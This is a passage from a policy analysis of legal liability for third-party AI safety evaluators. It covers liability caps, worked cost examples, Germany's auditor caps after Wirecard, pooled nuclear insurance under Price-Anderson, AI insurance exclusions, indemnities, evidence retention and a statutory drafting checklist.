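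On the other side, ACT-IAC, a group with members from government and the technology industry, proposed giving external auditors liability waivers, greater access and the right to publish. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted narrow safe harbours against "undue liability risk or retaliation" for those who take part in good-faith audits. Neither quoted comment specifies whether the protection should cover claims by injured strangers. Ema and colleagues do not say how far their suggested exemption should go either, though their example of a car accident suggests they had such claims in mind.

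Brundage and colleagues reject blanket immunity and would protect only auditors that test in good faith under disclosed rules, handle sensitive information properly and break no other law. The paper's contributors include people from evaluators, UL Solutions, Fathom and the AI insurance company AIUC, but it does not commit those organizations to its proposals. No evaluator, insurer or group representing victims is well known to have adopted its own position on victims' claims.

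Langenbucher opposes strict liability for AI evaluators and observes that hardly anyone has proposed it, but does not call for immunity either. Among legislators, Obernolte and Trahan have gone furthest towards immunity. Their bill would protect a careless or even reckless IVO from claims by victims of a catastrophe, even if it had not followed an approved method or disclosed what it had not tested.

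## Set the cap, the insurance and the contract terms

If legislators make careless evaluators liable to victims, they also have to make sure the evaluators can pay. A single large award could bankrupt an evaluator and leave most of the victims unpaid. A cap on liability can keep the evaluator in business, but victims still won't be fully compensated unless someone else covers the rest.

### What a year of clearances would cost

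Suppose the evaluator in the hypothetical case does 20 clearances a year at $2 million each, for $40 million in annual revenue. Assume each clearance carries a 1 percent chance that the evaluator is careless and an attack like the hypothetical one follows, and that the victims then win $60 million, the sum a lost-chance rule would produce. The expected cost is $600,000 per clearance, or 30 percent of the fee.

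The evaluator could try to raise its fee by that much, but one award would still take a year and a half's revenue. If the 20 clearances are independent, a year's work has about an 18 percent chance of leading to at least one award. The evaluator could easily go bankrupt before the higher fees had built up a large enough reserve.

A cap of $20 million per attack cuts the evaluator's expected cost to $200,000 per clearance. It also leaves $40 million of the award unpaid, which shifts an average of $400,000 per clearance from the evaluator to the victims.

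| Assumptions | Expected cost per clearance without a cap | Expected cost with a $20 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance, $60 million award | $600,000 (30% of the fee) | $200,000 (10%) |
| 0.1% chance, $60 million award | $60,000 (3%) | $20,000 (1%) |
| 5% chance, $60 million award | $3 million (150%) | $1 million (50%) |
| 1% chance, $3 million award | $30,000 (1.5%) | $30,000 (1.5%) |
| 1% chance, $405 million award | $4.05 million (about 200%) | $200,000 (10%) |

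Nobody knows the probability that a clearance will contribute to a disaster. One percent is probably too high, because an evaluator with 20 clearances a year would then contribute to a disaster about once every five years. At 0.1 percent, even uncapped liability would add little to the fee on average, and the main reason for a cap would be that one award could put the evaluator out of business.

The effect of the cap also depends on how widely awards vary. If nine awards in ten are for $10 million and the tenth is for $510 million, the average is still $60 million, but the cap now reduces the expected cost to $110,000. Victims recover the full award in the nine smaller cases and about 4 percent of it in the largest.

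A cap on damages does not limit legal fees, which even a careful evaluator may have to pay. If victims sue after 2 percent of clearances and each defence costs $5 million, legal fees average $100,000 per clearance.

A low cap can also weaken an evaluator's financial reason to test carefully. In the earlier comparison of liability rules, a $60,000 test cut the chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points. For an evaluator that could lose $50 million, the test was worth running because it saved $100,000 in expected damages. With a $20 million cap, it saves only $40,000, which is less than it costs. The cap would have to be at least $30 million for the test to pay for itself. Legislators could keep the $20 million cap if they removed it for any evaluator that skipped a required test.

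### When one blind spot affects every client

An evaluator probably uses many of the same tests for all its clients. If a test misses a dangerous ability in one model, it may well miss the same ability in others. Criminals who learn how to exploit one model can also try the method on the rest.

In the extreme case, all 20 clearances have a 1 percent chance each year of failing together. The evaluator's expected cost is still $12 million a year, but it now comes from a 1 percent chance of owing $1.2 billion. A cap of $20 million per attack would still leave the evaluator owing $400 million, or ten years' revenue.

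Insurers can cover thousands of drivers because one driver's crash does not make the others more likely to crash. They can't spread risk this way if several evaluators rely on the same public test, or if their clients build on the same open-weight model. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, from the insurance newsletter insuranceintel, lists correlated failures among the main difficulties in insuring AI. The others are working out which of several suppliers caused a loss, and settling claims when nobody has kept the logs, prompts and version records.

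Insurers usually limit what they will pay in a year as well as for each claim. If both limits were $20 million, the victims of 20 attacks in one year would share $20 million, or $1 million per attack.

A compulsory list of tests would help courts judge whether an evaluator was careful, but it would make this problem worse because evaluators would be more likely to miss the same things. A regulator could reduce this danger by requiring each evaluator to add some tests of its own and by changing part of the list every year.

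### Germany's caps before and after Wirecard

Germany limits by statute what an auditor owes for a bad audit. Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany* (2021) sets out how the limits changed on 1 July 2021, after the Wirecard scandal:

| Company audited | Cap per audit before the reform | Cap for ordinary negligence since the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company | €4 million | €16 million |
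| Unlisted bank or insurer | €1 million | €4 million |
| Other company | €1 million | €1.5 million |

The old caps applied even if the auditor had been grossly negligent, but since the reform, gross negligence removes the cap for auditors of listed companies.

Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after about €2 billion on its balance sheet turned out to be missing. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) reports that Germany's audit watchdog did not establish criminal intent, and that without it the old law would cap EY's liability in a civil case at €4 million. A person familiar with discussions at the firm told the newspaper that EY was "rather pleased". The cap is 0.2 percent of the missing money, and even if a court allowed €4 million for each of the five audits from 2014 to 2018, the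 total would be 1 percent.

The old law's main fault was that it capped an auditor's liability at the same amount for gross negligence as for an ordinary mistake. Raising the cap to €16 million would not have changed that, so the exception for gross negligence was probably the more important reform. Such an exception would matter less for a small AI evaluator, because removing the cap exposes only the assets the evaluator has beyond its insurance.

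Baker McKenzie warned that insurers might hesitate to cover the new risk or raise premiums drastically, and doubted that the law would prevent another scandal. Auditors have kept working for listed German companies since the law changed, but EY and its main rivals can absorb losses that would close an AI evaluator.

The caps do not determine how thousands of investors, who had no contract with EY, can bring their claims. German law lets a court decide common questions once, in a model case that binds the other claimants. In February 2025, Bavaria's highest court held that the version of that law at issue did not cover claims over EY's audit opinions. The law firm Heuking (2025) explains that this version applied to companies that issue securities and to others who must inform the market or choose to, and the court did not think that giving an audit opinion put an auditor in either group.

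The Bundesgerichtshof confirmed that decision in October 2026, as Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports. The model case therefore cannot settle the claims against EY, according to Schebitz's *Wirecard* (2026). The investors who appealed lost, but investors' lawyers welcomed the ruling because they want to resume individual lawsuits that courts had suspended, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). More than six years after the collapse, courts still have to decide in those lawsuits whether EY owes the investors anything. A legislature that lets victims sue AI evaluators should therefore also say whether victims can sue together.

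### Pooled cover for nuclear accidents

In 1957, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which set up a way to pay victims of a rare disaster, a nuclear accident. The Act requires commercial reactor owners to accept all liability to the public for nuclear damage. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Victims therefore don't have to work out whether the owner, a supplier or an inspector was to blame.

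The owner of each site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible surcharge of 5 percent, the insurance and the owners' payments provide about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay anything beyond that, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

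No owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

The scheme has never faced a disaster on that scale, and no American accident has exceeded the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, including legal costs. Insurance adjusters began paying evacuated families' living expenses soon after the accident, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Critics call the American cap a subsidy because it spares owners the full cost of insuring against such an event.

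The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, or 0.3 percent of the $500 million limit. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells this cover, describes the limit as a total for the site's lifetime, so each claim permanently reduces it. By comparison, the AI evaluator with a 1 percent risk per clearance and a $20 million cap would expect to owe $4 million a year, or 20 percent of the cap. An insurer that believed those figures would charge more than $4 million a year or refuse to cover the evaluator.

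An AI scheme could copy the second layer. If ten large developers each promised to pay up to $50 million after an attack, together they could cover $500 million. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator would pay its capped $20 million and each developer would pay $4 million toward the rest of the $60 million award. Each developer would also have a reason to complain if a rival hired a lax evaluator.

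The scheme could also require the developer to pay victims first and then let it recover up to the cap from a careless evaluator. This would simplify victims' claims and still give evaluators some reason to be careful. The arrangement would be hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose developers may be small, abroad or out of business by the time of an attack. A reactor's owner is easier to find, since the reactor cannot be copied and the owner needs a licence to run it.

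### What insurers will cover

Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover injuries to outsiders. Verisk, whose policy wording much of the industry uses, wrote the exclusions at insurers' request, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that the standard exclusion removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The patients' claims in the hypothetical case are for bodily injury.

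Insurers do not have to use the wording. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that more insurers were filing AI exclusions with regulators, but that nobody yet knew how many would use them or how broad they would be. One specialist expected rapid adoption in most kinds of policy. In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By November, the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

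A policy that doesn't mention AI may not help much either. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, where such policies could lead to disputes over professional mistakes and third-party claims.

No professional policy designed for AI evaluators is well known, and it is hard to establish whether any insurer sells one, or at what limits, because insurers seldom publish the terms they negotiate with individual clients. An evaluator can presumably buy an ordinary professional policy, but it should check the exclusions before relying on it. Professional policies often exclude bodily injury, while general liability policies often exclude mistakes in professional services, so an evaluator could buy both and find that neither covers the patients' injuries. Exclusions for cyberattacks could cause the same problem.

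Professional policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the work was done. If the evaluator closes in 2028 and a criminal uses the open-weight model in 2029, there may be no policy to cover the claim. A law that requires insurance should therefore require cover that continues after the evaluator closes.

The EU's AI Act requires only "appropriate" insurance for notified bodies, which leaves these questions open. Langenbucher thinks the requirement is more likely to protect the company that pays for the certificate than the people its product injures. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' pending requests to exclude AI from their policies, and to require explicit AI cover from developers that sell to the state. Governments could impose the same condition on evaluators, and could cover part of the risk themselves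 for a few years, until insurers had enough claims to set a price.

Insurance pays victims, but it can also make the evaluator less careful. If the policy covers everything above the first $1 million, the $60,000 test saves the evaluator only $2,000 in damages. The insurer would have to push the evaluator to be careful by inspecting its methods, charging higher premiums for weak ones, or refusing to pay if it skipped a listed test. Refusing to pay would leave victims without compensation when the evaluator had been careless, so a better rule would make the insurer pay them and then recover the money from the evaluator.

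### The contract with the developer

The evaluator's contract with the developer cannot settle what the evaluator owes the patients, because the patients never agreed to it. If the contract limits liability to the $2 million fee, the developer can recover no more than $2 million, but the patients can still claim $60 million. The contract can affect their claim by defining what the evaluator agreed to test and determining what evidence is kept.

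Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant outsiders access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees. The scope clause is probably the most important. Ema and colleagues point out that when no law requires an AI audit, the parties have to agree on why it is needed, what it will examine, when it will happen and who will do it. The hypothetical evaluator's contract should name the version of the model, the dangers to test for, and whether the tests include retrained copies. A narrow scope protects the evaluator only if the evaluator's public statement is equally narrow.

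A limit on liability between the evaluator and the developer is reasonable, since the developer knows its model better and can refuse the terms. The limit should not protect an evaluator that invents a result. The developer also should not be able to waive the limit in return for a favourable report, which it could do if the parties could renegotiate after the results came in.

#### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to pay what someone else owes. If the developer indemnifies the evaluator against outsiders' claims, the patients can still sue the evaluator, and the developer reimburses it. This can help victims when the evaluator has little money. It doesn't help if the developer is bankrupt, which is when victims are most likely to need to collect from the evaluator.

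A full indemnity also weakens the evaluator's independence. The evaluator no longer loses money by skipping a test, and it has a reason to protect the finances of the company it is judging, because the indemnity is worth only what that company can pay. The developer will often insist on controlling the evaluator's legal defence, and its lawyers might then discourage the evaluator's staff from saying that the developer withheld information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long refused to treat an auditor as independent of a client that indemnifies it for the auditor's negligence.

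A narrower indemnity avoids most of this. The developer could cover claims caused by false information it gave the evaluator, and the cost of defending honest findings, while the evaluator remained responsible for its own carelessness. The developer could also pay the insurance premium as part of the fee. An insurer would then run the defence, and the cover would not depend on the developer's solvency. But the same insurer might also cover the developer. Langenbucher notes that insurers may insist on outside evaluators to reduce their exposure, so an insurer with both companies as clients could have conflicting incentives about revealing a bad evaluation.

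#### Evidence and corrections

Developers often want outsiders to delete confidential material when a project ends. Deletion could destroy the evaluator's best defence and the victims' best evidence, and after Andersen's experience an evaluator should be wary of any clause that requires it early. The contract should let the evaluator keep its test records, its reasons for leaving tests out and the model's digital fingerprint for as long as anyone can sue, and show them to a court, a regulator and its insurer.

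Under German law, a client's right to see its auditor's files may expire before a well-hidden fraud is discovered. According to a briefing by the law firm SZA, the Bundesgerichtshof held in a Wirecard case about access to EY's information that the time limit for a client's claim to such information starts, at the latest, when the auditor delivers its written report.

The evaluator also needs permission to disclose its own errors. If it discovers three months after the release that one of its tests gave a false result, a strict confidentiality clause could stop it from telling anyone except the developer, who may prefer silence. The contract could let the evaluator notify the regulator and publicly withdraw its clearance if the developer has not acted by a deadline, for example within 72 hours. Even for an open-weight model, a warning would give hospitals a chance to strengthen their defences.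 An evaluator that knows of a serious error and says nothing also risks losing any cap that excludes deliberate or grossly negligent conduct.

### A drafting checklist

The table applies if legislators have chosen liability for carelessness, with protection for evaluators that follow an approved method. The sums come from the hypothetical case.

| Item | A workable rule | Common mistake | How the mistake shows |
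|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Anyone physically injured, or whose property is damaged, by a danger the evaluator agreed to test for; victims may sue together | Limiting claims to people who relied on the clearance | A customer who read the certificate can sue, but the patients cannot |
| Standard of care | What a reasonable evaluator would have done at the time, including any test on the official list | Requiring only "appropriate" testing | Each side's expert gives a different definition, and the statute does not help the judge choose |
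| Safe conduct | Protection for following a current approved method, disclosing its limits and reporting known flaws | Approving a method with no expiry date | An evaluator wins after using an old test that it knew criminals could get round |
| Cap and exceptions | $20 million per attack, with injured people paid first and no cap for gross negligence, dishonesty or skipping a required test | Not saying whether the cap applies to each claimant, attack or year | One hundred patients each claim up to $20 million, and the insurer offers them $200,000 each |
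| Compulsory cover | Insurance at least equal to the cap, including bodily injury and criminal misuse of AI, that continues after the evaluator closes | Setting the sum but not what the policy must cover | The evaluator has obeyed the law, but its insurer rejects the patients' claims under an AI exclusion |
| Fund for the remainder | A levy on clearances, or a promise by all large developers to contribute after an attack | Promising compensation without saying who pays | The unpaid $40 million waits for a vote in the legislature |
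| Time limit | Three years after the victim could have learned of the evaluator's mistake, and no more than ten years after the clearance | Allowing only two or three years from the clearance | A criminal uses a downloaded copy in the fourth year, and the victims' claim has expired before their injury |
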